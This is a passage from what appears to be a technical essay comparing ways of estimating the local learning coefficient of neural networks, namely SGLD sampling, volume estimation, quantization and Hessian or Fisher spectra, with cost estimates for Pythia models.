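The correlation between the Metropolis estimates and causal effects also depended on how the noise was scaled. It rose from 0.64 to 0.86 when all the weights received equal noise instead of noise in proportion to the typical size of each group.

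### Volumes and rounding

One could also measure the volume in the volume law directly. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), Scherlis and Belrose pick random directions from the trained network and measure how far they can go along each before leaving the region of similar behaviour. In n dimensions, the volume is proportional to the average of the nth power of that distance.

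This average is very hard to estimate because the distance the region extends in each direction is raised to the power of the number of parameters. With 1,000 parameters, a direction in which the region extends 1% further contributes about 21,000 times as much. The true average depends on rare, very flat directions that random sampling almost never finds, so the simple estimate is nearly always too low. Scherlis and Belrose therefore sample flatter directions more often and correct for this in the average. If the adjustment makes the region perfectly round, a single direction gives the exact volume. For very small networks they base the adjustment on the Hessian, so the method needs curvature information to work well.

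Estimating an LLC this way would require volumes at two or more tolerances, and the estimate would be the slope of log volume against log tolerance. Changing the units of the parameters wouldn't affect this slope, because it multiplies all the volumes by the same factor. But measuring along straight lines can miss much of a curved valley. In a two-parameter network that outputs ab times its input, all settings with the same product ab work equally well, and they lie on a hyperbola that a straight line soon leaves.

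An even simpler option is to skip the LLC and use quantization, plotting the critical number of rounding levels at each checkpoint. If the search takes 100 loss evaluations, each on one batch of 32 full-length sequences, it would use about 8% of the compute for an SGLD estimate on Pythia-6.9B, or around 18 minutes instead of 3.5 hours. Small errors in the loss matter little when the tolerance is 0.5, whereas SGLD multiplies them by nβ.

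However, the critical number is coarse. In the scheme that Urdshals and colleagues used, it takes only even values, so near 16 it can't show a change smaller than 12.5% without interpolation. The rounding method also failed at step 90,000 for both Pythia-14M and Pythia-70M. If quantization replaces the LLC estimates, it can no longer serve as an independent check on them.

### The case for SGLD

The main argument for SGLD is that curvature doesn't capture the degeneracy that singular learning theory studies. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that the usual formula for the volume of a low-loss region divides by the square root of the Hessian's determinant. If any direction has no curvature, the determinant is zero and the formula fails.

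Urdshals and colleagues prove that a code exists for n observations whose length exceeds the ideal by about λ log n, where λ is the learning coefficient, while curvature affects only smaller terms. Increasing the curvature in one direction 100-fold adds about 3.3 bits to the code, however much data there is. Making a direction completely flat saves 10 bits with a million observations and 19 bits with 300 billion.

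Singular directions can also appear when researchers study one component at a time. Ji and colleagues give the example of the loss (y + x²)². With both parameters free, this is an ordinary valley with an LLC of 1/2. With y fixed at zero, the loss is x⁴ and the LLC is 1/4, but the Fisher spectrum for x alone would be zero.

*Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) offers some evidence on both sides. It directly measures how fast the loss grows along individual flat directions in a small network. A direction along which the loss grows as u⁶, for example, contributes 1/6 to the LLC. Networks trained with two different optimizers had the same growth rate in such a direction, but the SGLD estimates for the surrounding block of parameters differed thirtyfold. SGLD therefore detected differences that the single direction could not show. However, when the study applied SGLD to one inactive unit, the simplest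 singular case, the estimate was negative and no choice of settings fixed it.

The finding that the loss in large models is almost wholly quadratic doesn't show that singular directions are rare, so it counts less heavily against SGLD than it seems to. A hypothetical head could have 100 directions in which the loss is 0.0005u² and another 100 in which it is 0.0001u⁴. Its total curvature would be 0.1, about the same as that of a typical first-layer head in Pythia-1B at the end of training. Its true LLC would be 75, with a third of that coming from the quartic directions. Those directions would add only 0.04% to the average loss at a spread of 0.025, and 0.1% to the LLC estimate at a ratio of 10,000 and a spread of 0.0125. Both are close to what Ji and colleagues measured.

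An SGLD chain held in the same region would miss these directions too. At a spread of 0.0125, the inverse temperature would need to be several thousand times higher before each direction contributed most of its 1/4, and chains already work poorly at much lower values. A chain can also reach the quartic terms by moving further out, but in Pythia-1B the standard settings moved the weights so far that the predictions changed completely. Estimates from the team's own far-moving SGLD chains tracked the size of the quartic terms over training, with a median partial correlation of 0.50, but those terms mostly followed a trend shared across the model and gave little information about a component's causal role.

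Hessian-vector products can also be approximated using only gradients, which reduces SGLD's practical advantage. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) does this by taking the difference between two gradients at slightly shifted parameters. *WinQ* (2026) computes the products for language models with standard PyTorch functions, using 200,000 tokens of training data.

Memory is a bigger obstacle. Each new vector's overlaps with all the earlier ones have to be removed, because rounding errors otherwise produce false duplicate eigenvalues, and this means storing every vector. For the whole of Pythia-6.9B, 32 vectors at 32 bits per number take 883 GB, compared with 110 GB for the four arrays of preconditioned SGLD. Memory is not a problem for single components, since the vectors for one head take only about half a gigabyte even at 64 bits.

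Ji and colleagues measured spectra only for single components on bracket strings, and nobody in this literature has compared a whole-model Fisher spectrum with an SGLD curve on ordinary text. For Pythia-1B, four probes of 32 Fisher-vector products each, on one batch of 65,536 tokens, would take 20 minutes per checkpoint, about two thirds of the compute for an SGLD estimate. The vectors would take up 129 GB at 32 bits, so most of them would have to be kept in the computer's main memory. If the two curves had the same shape, the SGLD estimate would add little information beyond curvature at that scale.
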